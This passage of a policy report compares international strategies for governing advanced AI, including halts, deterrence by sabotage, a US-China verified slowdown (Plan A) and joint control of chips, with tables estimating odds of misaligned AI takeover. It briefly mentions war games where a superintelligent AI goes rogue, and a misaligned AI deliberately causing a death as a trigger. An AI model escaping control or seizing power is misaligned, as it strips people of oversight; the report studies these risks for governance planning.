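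Proponents would share the benefits with excluded countries and promise to respect their sovereignty. The small size of the offer is a problem. MacAskill sets aside 10% of equity for countries in good standing, with half divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, China would get about 0.9% of the total equity. In return, it would have to give up independent frontier development while a project under American leadership built superintelligence. China could buy a larger share as a later investor, but the United States could still outvote it on every ordinary decision.

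This repeats the mistake in the Baruch Plan. The weaker side has to give up its best leverage at the start and trust the stronger side to keep its promises at the end. A promise of sovereignty is hard to enforce against an organization that controls superintelligence. China would be better protected if it had chips, kill switches and a share of the encryption keys from the start, but those are the things Washington would be least willing to give it.

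Sharing the technology itself also has risks. Under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program, the United States gave other countries nuclear knowledge in return for a promise not to build weapons. Summerscales lists India and Pakistan among the countries that received help for peaceful nuclear work and later developed bombs. A joint AI project could share money, medicines and limited access to its models much more safely than it could share the models themselves.

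### Why would the United States join?

A country that is already ahead in AI gives up some freedom by sharing control, but MacAskill thinks the United States could gain enough in return to make this worthwhile. Partners would help pay for training runs that might cost $1 trillion each by the end of the decade. They could also guarantee that the project gets chips first, and foreign researchers might be more willing to work on AI that no single country controls.

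The partners could also make it less attractive for the United States to build advanced AI alone. The Netherlands could withhold the lithography machines that chip factories need, and all of them could close their markets to American AI. They could also build a competitor, as France, Germany, Spain and Britain did when they created Airbus to challenge Boeing. MacAskill suggests they form a coalition before they approach Washington. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc over Intelsat, which improved their bargaining position and also suited the Americans, who had fewer separate talks to hold.

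These threats are more believable if governments think an intelligence explosion is near, since the partners would then fear losing all their influence. MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely in that case. But the same belief could also push the United States toward dominance, because victory would look more valuable.

The partners may also lose their leverage. Forethought notes that the United States depends on its allies much more for AI than it did for satellites, but that this could change if it built its own chip industry or already owned enough chips to develop AGI. Countries that want a say in decisions would therefore have to ask for it while the United States still needs their factories.

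## How published comparisons rank the strategies

Several groups have compared overall strategies since 2024. Each group divides the options differently, so readers have to match up the categories before comparing the conclusions. Co-production barely appears in any of the comparisons.

### Ranking by alignment difficulty and timelines

Martin and colleagues (2024) compared three strategies drawn from the literature and discussions with experts. "Cooperative Development" lets several developers continue under regulation while governments and companies build defenses against dangerous AI, so it combines standardization with immunization. "Strategic Advantage" is dominance by the United States or a small group of allies. "Global Moratorium" is relinquishment that eventually ends.

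The result is a heat map, a grid whose colors show which strategy is preferable for each combination of timelines and alignment difficulty. In simplified form, it looks like this:

| Alignment | AI within about 5 years | 5 to 20 years | More than 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic Advantage, or a moratorium if AI is extremely close | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
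| Moderately hard | Strategic Advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative Development or Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative Development |

Cooperation is the best strategy if there are decades to prepare, even if alignment is very hard, because regulators can learn, defenses can spread and researchers may find a safer kind of AI. If there are only a few years, developers have too much reason to race or break the rules, while a single national project can put as much effort into alignment as its leaders choose. But if alignment is nearly impossible, only a moratorium helps, because it doesn't matter who builds the AI.

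The map is drawn for a reader who starts out indifferent among the three strategies, so it shows how the two variables should shift someone's opinion. Other considerations can outweigh that shift. For example, a reader who is sure that a bid for dominance would start a war should still oppose one when AI is close and easy to align, but less firmly. The map also leaves out political feasibility. Martin and colleagues thought governments were most likely to adopt Cooperative Development and least likely to adopt a moratorium.

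They used "extremely close" to mean AI arriving in 2027, a date some recent extrapolations suggest. If those extrapolations are right, the map favors a moratorium when alignment is either easy or very hard. But Martin and colleagues warn that a failed moratorium could be much worse than none, because it might slow the most careful developers more than the others.

The map's main weakness is that it combines immunization and standardization into one strategy. Immunization fails if attackers have a large advantage, but common rules could still keep dangerous models away from many of those attackers. If the combination is rated well, readers can't tell which of the two deserves the rating.

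### MIRI's ratings of four strategies

In May 2025 Barnett and Scher rated four strategies by risk. They use "bad lock-in" to mean that the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
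| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The first strategy is relinquishment and the second is dominance. Light-Touch leaves AI companies mostly alone, and would count as immunization only if someone also invested heavily in defense. Threat of Sabotage resembles MAIM, in which rivals threaten to disrupt each other's AI projects. Standardization has no separate row, and co-production appears only as a possible step after a halt. MIRI was still using the same four categories in April 2026.

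The Halt does at least as well as every alternative in every column, so it comes first however a reader weighs the four risks, even if they think alignment is easy and ignore the loss-of-control column. The order of the other strategies depends on the weights. For example, the national project is better than Light-Touch at preventing misuse but worse on war and lock-in.

The Halt leads partly because the four columns of ratings leave out two drawbacks that Barnett and Scher list, "difficult to implement" and "slow AI benefits." Its low rating for war also seems to apply to a halt that every major power has accepted. Enforcing one against a nuclear power could be far more dangerous.

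### The case for deterrence

Two months earlier, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, had rejected a moratorium and chosen deterrence. They considered three existing strategies and found a fatal flaw in each:

- A hands-off strategy would impose no safety tests, chip export controls or limits on open release. They think attackers have the advantage in biology and against critical infrastructure, where software can go unpatched for years because the system must never stop or the software's maker has closed.
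- A voluntary moratorium would begin when AI showed dangerous abilities such as hacking. But those are the abilities that militaries want, and without verification each side would continue in secret.
- A monopoly would require something like a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Satellites could easily see it, many of the researchers it needed would be Chinese citizens, and China would not wait quietly for it to succeed.

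Besides MAIM, their own "Multipolar Strategy" has states keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states, and stay competitive by making their own chips and adopting AI in their economies and armed forces. The strategy is closest to standardization because rivals continue to develop AI separately, and Parikh lists "parts of MAIM" under that heading. But the strategy relies more on threats than on agreed safety rules.

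The objection to a moratorium is weaker now that MIRI has published a draft treaty with chip tracking and inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss co-production only briefly. They treat a "CERN for AI" as a kind of monopoly that is less popular with policymakers, but that is not evidence that it would fail.

The two comparisons differ most on sabotage. Barnett and Scher think it carries a high risk of war, while Hendrycks and colleagues think it could keep the peace. Both groups reject an American race for dominance, and this agreement is more informative than either group's support for its own proposal.

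### How forecasts drive the choice

Amadori and colleagues (September 2025) don't rank strategies. They sort experts by what they expect AI to do, which explains much of the disagreement about strategy. The three resulting "doctrines" differ on two questions:

| Doctrine | Will AI soon far exceed people? | Will its operators control it? | Strategy it makes attractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Yes | Yes | Dominance |
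| Extinction | Yes | No | Relinquishment |
| Replacement | No, or not in a way that overturns the world order | Mostly yes | Immunization and ordinary regulation |

The last column is inferred from the forecasts. Amadori and colleagues say that Aschenbrenner, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun each fit cleanly into one doctrine. Many others hedge. Amodei, whose essays supply part of the argument for dominance, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10% to 25%.

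Someone who expects AI to be an ordinary technology may still want to beat China for commercial reasons, so a forecast doesn't fully determine a strategy. Amadori and colleagues worry about this mixture of motives. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held very different ideas of what the bombs could do. They want governments to start coordinating before forecasts converge, since by then relations may be too poor for an agreement.

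### The odds in *AI 2040*

The newest comparison accompanies the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Its recommended strategy, Plan A, combines standardization with pacing. It would let existing companies keep training their own models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), they would do so in data centers that both countries can audit, under a ceiling on capabilities that both raise together. Each country would regulate its own companies while others checked (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

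Eli Lifland estimated how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports the figures, along with the range of odds that five of the project's authors gave for each plan actually happening:

| Plan | Closest category | Avoids takeover by misaligned AI | Great future | Odds of happening |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: verified international slowdown | Standardization with pacing | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
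| B: sabotage China, then spend the lead on safety | Dominance | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | National pacing | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends part of its lead on safety | Pacing by one company | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | Dominance with little caution | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Plan S, an indefinite halt, has no figures. The authors think it might be better than Plan A but expect it to collapse within about a decade. The race would then resume with less progress on safety, because researchers would have had only older models to study. Astral Codex Ten gives two more reasons not to wait too long. Arms control treaties often lapse, and someone who hid 1.5% of the world's AI chips might gain a decisive advantage after more than a decade. The AI Futures Project and MIRI therefore disagree mainly about how long a halt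 could last.

Which plan is best to campaign for depends on how much a campaign could raise the plan's probability, as well as on how good its outcome would be. By Lifland's figures, moving 10 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, an international deal, would cut the overall risk of takeover by 4.7 points. Moving the same 10 points to Plan C+, domestic regulation, would cut it by 2. A campaign for domestic regulation would therefore reduce the risk more if it moved more than 2.35 times as much probability as a campaign for an international deal. That is plausible, because Congress can pass a law without China's consent.

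The authors disagree more about racing than about Plan A. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover range from 70% to 81% under Plan A, but from 10% (Daniel Kokotajlo) to 55% (Ryan Greenblatt) under Plan D. Plan A would raise that chance by at least 60 percentage points in Kokotajlo's view and by at most 26 in Greenblatt's. A government that shared Greenblatt's view would have much less reason to accept a burdensome treaty than one that shared Kokotajlo's.

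Lifland estimates that even the highest-rated plan leaves a 28% risk of takeover. That is more than 90,000 times the risk of igniting the atmosphere that the physicist Arthur Compton considered acceptable before the first atomic test, which Hendrycks and colleagues give as three in a million.

### Surveys of experts

Surveys could show whether people outside these groups share their preferences, but most of the available ones cover other questions. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues found overwhelming support among 51 experts for practices such as outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities. Those practices fit several strategies, so the result doesn't favor one. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future*, Brandt and Segal asked foreign policy experts what they expect by 2035, not which strategy they would choose.

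The informal *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, held on an online forum, came closer. Voters most strongly supported pausing AI immediately if the whole world did so. They gave almost no support to a unilateral pause and strongly opposed never building AGI. But only about 30 people voted, and the poll's author warns that they may not be typical. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way for a result of 50%. A commenter on Parikh's essay was considering surveying governance researchers on which of the five strategies they prefer.

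### What the rankings rest on

Without such a survey, the rankings rest on the judgment of a few small groups. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. The heat map uses two variables, and MIRI's table doesn't vary the conditions.

Three of the four groups that judge strategies also advocate one. MIRI favors a halt, Hendrycks and colleagues favor the deterrence they proposed, and the AI Futures Project favors its own Plan A. Kokotajlo calls Plan A the least bad plan he knows of in an 80,000 Hours piece, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. People propose what they think is best, so this doesn't make them wrong, but an advocate can easily compare a detailed version of one strategy with a crude version of another. For example, the moratorium that Hendrycks and colleagues reject has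 no verification, and MIRI's alternatives to a halt don't include common rules with inspectors.

Translating the verdicts into the five categories also reveals large gaps:

| Comparison | Dominance | Relinquishment | Immunization | Standardization | Co-production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and colleagues | Best if AI is close and controllable | Best if alignment is very hard or AI is extremely close | Best with long timelines, combined with standardization | Best with long timelines, combined with immunization | Not rated |
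| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected if nothing limits access | Closest to their proposal | Dismissed briefly |
| Barnett and Scher | Rejected | Best | Judged too weak | Not rated | Possible after a halt |
| AI Futures Project | Worse than Plan A | Perhaps as good as Plan A | Not rated | Best, with pacing | Not rated |

No comparison examines co-production in any depth, so its absence from the top of the rankings is only weak evidence against it. Dominance does worst overall, although the heat map shows it as the better choice under some conditions.

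All four also predate the acceleration that METR measured in autumn 2026 and the companies' public calls for pacing. Those calls make a slowdown more feasible than the authors could have assumed, but faster progress leaves less time to negotiate one. Hamamoto reports that in September Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Plan A's agreement with China begins in 2029, so by this estimate it has about an even chance of coming too late.

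### A test in three imagined worlds

We can also compare strategies by how each would fail in different futures. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, developed five possible futures to help governments make decisions under uncertainty. Three simpler futures are enough to distinguish the five strategies here. In the slow future, AI takes 20 years to automate most work. In the two fast futures, it goes from partly automating that work to far outperforming people within a year. All three otherwise start from today's conditions, with the United States some months ahead of China and no treaty in force.

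The table applies Parikh's conditions and shows which one each strategy would fail first:

| Strategy | Slow progress, easy alignment | Fast progress, hard alignment | Fast progress, easy alignment, strong offense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | A lasting lead | Control of its own AI | Rivals that neither attack nor steal the models |
| Relinquishment | A strong reason to stop | Time to agree and verify | A strong reason to stop |
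| Immunization | None, if governments pay for defenses | AI that people can trust with defense | Defenses that keep up with attacks |
| Standardization | None, if regulators update the rules | Time to build an inspectorate | Time to build an inspectorate |
| Co-production | A strong reason to pool resources | Time to found the project | Time to found the project |

If progress is slow and alignment is easy, immunization and standardization do best. There is time for hospitals to replace old software, for builders to refit ventilation systems, and even for an inspectorate to develop as slowly as the IAEA's did. A bid for dominance would alarm rivals for little gain, since they would have many years to catch up. Because companies can already build AI that does what they intend, few voters would accept a halt and few governments would surrender control to a joint project. The heat map also favors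 Cooperative Development in this case.

**If progress is fast and alignment is hard**, the winner of a race would lose control of its AI, so relinquishment is the only strategy whose goal fits the danger. Governments would be in a stag hunt, with very little time to establish trust. MIRI's draft treaty gives members 120 days to find and declare their computing clusters, so it could take effect within the year only if governments signed it in the first few months. Existing chip registries would improve the odds considerably.

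The other strategies could not easily replace it. Defenses built at human speed would arrive too late, and nobody could trust AI to build them faster. Even if inspectors arrived in time, no developer could pass a serious safety test, so standardization would become a moratorium. A joint project would come too late if its founders needed two years to agree, as Intelsat's did.

Dominance looks most attractive in a world with fast progress, easy alignment and strong offense, and the heat map also favors it unless AI is extremely close. The leader could control its AI, widen its lead quickly and keep the most dangerous abilities away from terrorists. But rivals would see the same prospect and would have powerful new ways to attack before the lead became decisive. Governments would find it hard to agree on a halt, because a low risk of losing control puts them in a prisoner's dilemma.

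Immunization would fail if anyone could download a model capable of designing a pathogen half a year after the first one appeared, because most buildings would still have their old ventilation. A full inspectorate would also come too late, but a narrower form of standardization might be ready in time. Only a few countries have developers near the frontier, and their governments could quickly ban the open release of such models. The ban would not stop theft, so those governments would also have to help the companies protect their models.

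## Combining strategies and switching between them

Each of those three worlds favors different strategies, and nobody knows which world is coming. Governments can pursue several strategies at once, or start with one and switch later. For example, Parikh suggests using relinquishment as a temporary step toward standardization. But Parikh doubts that many intermediate goals suit every strategy. If few do, a policy that helps one strategy today could obstruct a later one.

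### Which strategies fit together

A halt and an inspectorate complement each other. Inspectors, test methods and chip records take years to build, and a halt keeps AI from outgrowing them in the meantime. Both also start with counting chips. A halt may be easier to accept if governments have already agreed on what will replace it.

Defenses make slow negotiations less risky. While governments talk, somebody may steal or release a dangerous model, and patched hospital software and stockpiled respirators would limit the harm. These defenses would not stop one of the negotiating countries from gaining a decisive lead, so they give little extra time to a government that fears its rival more than terrorists.

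Immunization conflicts with relinquishment if it relies on giving everyone the best models, because a ban works only if every group able to break it complies. If each group has an independent 98% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 90% for five groups but 36% for fifty. Open release increases the number of such groups, and nobody can undo it. A government that may want a ban later therefore has a reason to limit open release now.

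Companies can also provide wide access to AI without making their models downloadable. Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified slowdown, dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the frontier and sell access to their models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told 80,000 Hours that the companies would keep the model files private so that terrorists couldn't remove the safeguards. Governments would also invest heavily in defenses, since the safeguards wouldn't stop all misuse.

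A policy that supports dominance can block a later agreement. American export controls have led to chip smuggling, and Kokotajlo fears that even Beijing may not know where all the smuggled chips are. In that case China could not prove that it was keeping a deal, even if it wanted to. Kokotajlo would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

### Keeping options open

Martin and colleagues favor cooperation in their heat map when there is plenty of time, and they also value it because it is easy to switch from cooperation to another strategy. Regulators can tighten their limits step by step until cooperation becomes a moratorium, or a country can start racing if its rivals won't cooperate. A race is much harder to leave, because it destroys the trust that an agreement would need. They think a moratorium could give way to cooperation, despite the risk of a hardware overhang, but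 probably not to a bid for dominance. The claim about dominance looks too strong, because a country that quits a moratorium can start racing at once.

An example shows what the option to stop is worth. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a government will find out which in a year. If it is easy, racing is worth 10 and cooperating is worth 8. If it is hard, only a halt has any value, and it is worth 5. A cooperating country has a 60% chance of arranging a halt in time, and a racing country has a 10% chance. The average values are then:

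cooperating = 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 5 = 5.5

racing = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 = 5.25

If a racing country could stop just as easily, racing would be worth 6.5 and would be the better choice. Racing would also be better, with a value of 5 against 4, if the government learned the truth too late to act on it. Flexibility is worth a sacrifice only if governments can recognize danger in time to respond.

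A country that stays free to switch strategies can also frighten its rival. In the stag hunt, each country holds back only if it trusts the other to do the same, and it is hard to trust a country that could start racing at any moment. Keeping the option to race therefore makes an agreement less stable, though the option to tighten limits reassures the other side.

Cooperation could turn into a race without anyone choosing one. Martin and colleagues warn that this could happen if the leading AI projects are all in one country and that country's government ends up controlling their technology. Other countries would then face a national project, whatever its original purpose.

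### The companies' turn in September

In September 2026, about two months after the Hugging Face attack, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted to slow down, even though their companies had competed for years. This looks like evidence that a race can be reversed.

The companies have changed course less than their statements suggest. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's new measures would delay the main milestones by weeks, and Amodei still rejects a pause. Their race was also easier to leave than the one Martin and colleagues had in mind, a national effort to beat China. None of the American companies expects another to attack it, and one government could order them all to slow down together, though that government called their appeal a hoax.

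Governments can change their minds quickly. Kokotajlo points out that the Trump administration used to condemn licensing for AI, then suddenly ordered Anthropic to stop deploying a model because it feared that users could bypass the safeguards. He also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union became allies after Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. But restraining a domestic company is easier than trusting a foreign rival, and it took an invasion to create the wartime alliance.

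The nuclear arms race is a closer parallel. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the superpowers did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. The events of September therefore fit Martin and colleagues' argument fairly well. Companies can begin to leave a commercial race, but the race would be much harder to stop once governments had staked their security on winning it.

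### Pause, negotiate, then fall back

Lifland and the AI Futures Project recommend that the United States pause development, then negotiate with China for Plan A or an indefinite halt. The United States would turn to Plan B only if the talks failed. It would then resume development slowly and try to hold China back.

In *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the two countries reach a deal in 2029, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. Astral Codex Ten expects the technology the countries would use to monitor each other's data centers to take one or two years to get ready, so people would have to do more of the inspecting at first. In the scenario, the countries pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as top human experts, and use that AI to work on alignment.

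Plan A also includes preparations for the deal's collapse. If it failed in 2033, both countries would have far more chips than when they signed it. Kokotajlo thinks a final step to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2029 might then take only a month. He therefore wants each country to be able to destroy the other's new chips without starting a war.

Two methods would make it less tempting to sign the deal, accumulate chips and then quit. One is to design new chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. Another is to build new data centers abroad, perhaps American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's home territory.

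Destroying chips would not erase what researchers had learned. If better algorithms kept reducing the computation needed for the same result by two-thirds each year, the remaining chips would be 81 times as effective after four years. Plan A includes measures to slow this research, but it also requires developers to publish their methods. One commenter, discussing the plan with the AI Futures Project, fears that somebody will publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and wants penalties for spreading such knowledge.

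The project replies that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant notes that if only the American and Chinese governments knew a dangerously efficient training method, each could use it in secret. Both replies are reasonable, but neither makes it safe to publish such a method. An exception for these methods would keep most of the benefits of openness.

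The two countries must also want a deal at the same time. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that a shared danger doesn't determine which country will be ahead afterwards. Plan A offers China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Friedman considers both the plan's attraction for China and a weakness. Kokotajlo agrees that this is a serious concession, though the United States would keep its advantage in compute. He expects Chinese leaders to want a deal once they realize they can't catch up, which is also when American leaders may feel the least need for one.

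A long American pause during the talks could ruin the fallback, Plan B, which uses the American lead to work on safety. With a nine-month lead, a six-month pause would leave three months if China kept moving at full speed, or six if China's progress halved because it relied heavily on copying American work. The talks could also last longer than six months. New START took nearly a year to negotiate, even though the United States and Russia had decades of practice at nuclear arms control.

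*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) raises a similar objection to companies stopping alone. Alexander wants people to work for a global pause but keep a backup plan, in which the companies most worried about alignment stay ahead for as long as they can. At the last moment, they would stop together and use their lead to study alignment with nearly superintelligent AI. A company that stops now would probably have no lead left by then. The same reasoning supports setting a deadline for any pause the United States begins without China.

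In July 2026 Kokotajlo suggested a less drastic first step, requiring frontier companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers. That would leave 20% for research and training, which he thinks now take about half. He guesses that the rule would slow progress by 25% to 50%. The United States could adopt it without China, then tighten or drop it depending on how China responded.

### From threats to joint control

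The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, begins with threats instead of a pause. It extends MAIM, a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. France, Britain and other countries that don't lead in AI would form a coalition open to everyone and announce in advance which kinds of projects they might act against. They would use these threats to bring the leading powers into an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, which would hold most frontier chips in a few secure facilities and coordinate development there.

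The organization could stop a dangerous project by cutting off access to its chips and models. Its members could use shared off-switches or, as a last resort, intervene alone, which would also protect them if the organization abused its power. This would be a form of co-production in which members keep the means to sabotage one another.

The argument for such tight control is that even if two countries had equally capable AI, one could still get ahead by letting AI automate its factories and army faster. Astral Codex Ten calculates that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the United States would pull ahead ninefold in ten years. Plan A would confine such growth to special zones that both countries monitor. The deterrence strategy would put the chips behind that growth under common control.

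Its model for making decisions is the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of six countries under a common authority to make another war between France and Germany harder. The authority first met in August 1952, more than two years after France proposed it in May 1950, even though the members were far friendlier than the United States and China are now.

The threats are also hard to believe, at least against the United States. Britain and France rely on it for much of their defense, so they would have a lot to lose by sabotaging an American data center. Threatening to withhold the machines that make advanced chips would be more credible, but would require the Netherlands to join.

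The order of the steps is also a problem. Sabotage is least dangerous when inspectors are already in place to prevent false alarms, but in this strategy the threats come before the inspectors. The proposal does include plans to make European countries more resilient if broad cooperation fails, and those would be useful even if the threats never worked.

### When a signal comes late

Both sequences depend on somebody recognizing when to take the next step:

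| Next step | Signal | Who judges it | If it comes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause American AI research | Progress is becoming too fast to control | The president and Congress | AI may already do most of the research |
| Begin Plan A | Both governments want a deal and can account for their chips | Washington and Beijing | The pause may have used up the American lead |
| Fall back on Plan B | Talks fail and China seems set on racing | Washington | Little lead remains to spend on safety |
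| Sabotage a project | It crosses a line that the coalition announced | Each state separately | The project may be too strong or too well hidden to stop |
| Give the international organization control | The leading powers decide that racing is too dangerous | Their governments | A leader may no longer need partners |

The signal for Plan B is easy to misread. In the AI Futures Project's own short scenarios, the talks fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. Such a breakdown would not show that China was set on racing, because Washington's own offer would have led to it. Washington could reduce this problem by offering equal inspections before concluding that China had refused a deal.

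Late signals are a common problem in the roughly 100 war games that the AI Futures Project has run. In some of them, the United States and China agree to shut AI down, but usually too late, for example after a superintelligent AI has gone rogue. Delay also matters more as AI progress speeds up. If the first doubling of capability takes twelve months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, a three-month delay in the first year allows a quarter of a doubling. The same delay starting at month 21 would allow at least seven doublings.

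Governments could save time by agreeing on a trigger beforehand. Martin and colleagues suggest starting a moratorium when AI can fully replace human researchers, or when a misaligned AI first deliberately causes a person's death. A death would be easier to recognize but might come too late. Automation of research would give earlier warning, but people could argue for months about whether it had happened, as Anthropic and Cotra already do about the company's acceleration threshold.

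A pause could borrow the snapback procedure from the Iran nuclear deal. When an agreed group of evaluators reported that AI had crossed the threshold, the pause would begin unless governments voted to prevent it. A false alarm would delay progress by a few weeks. The same procedure would be far too dangerous for sabotage, because a false alarm could start a war.
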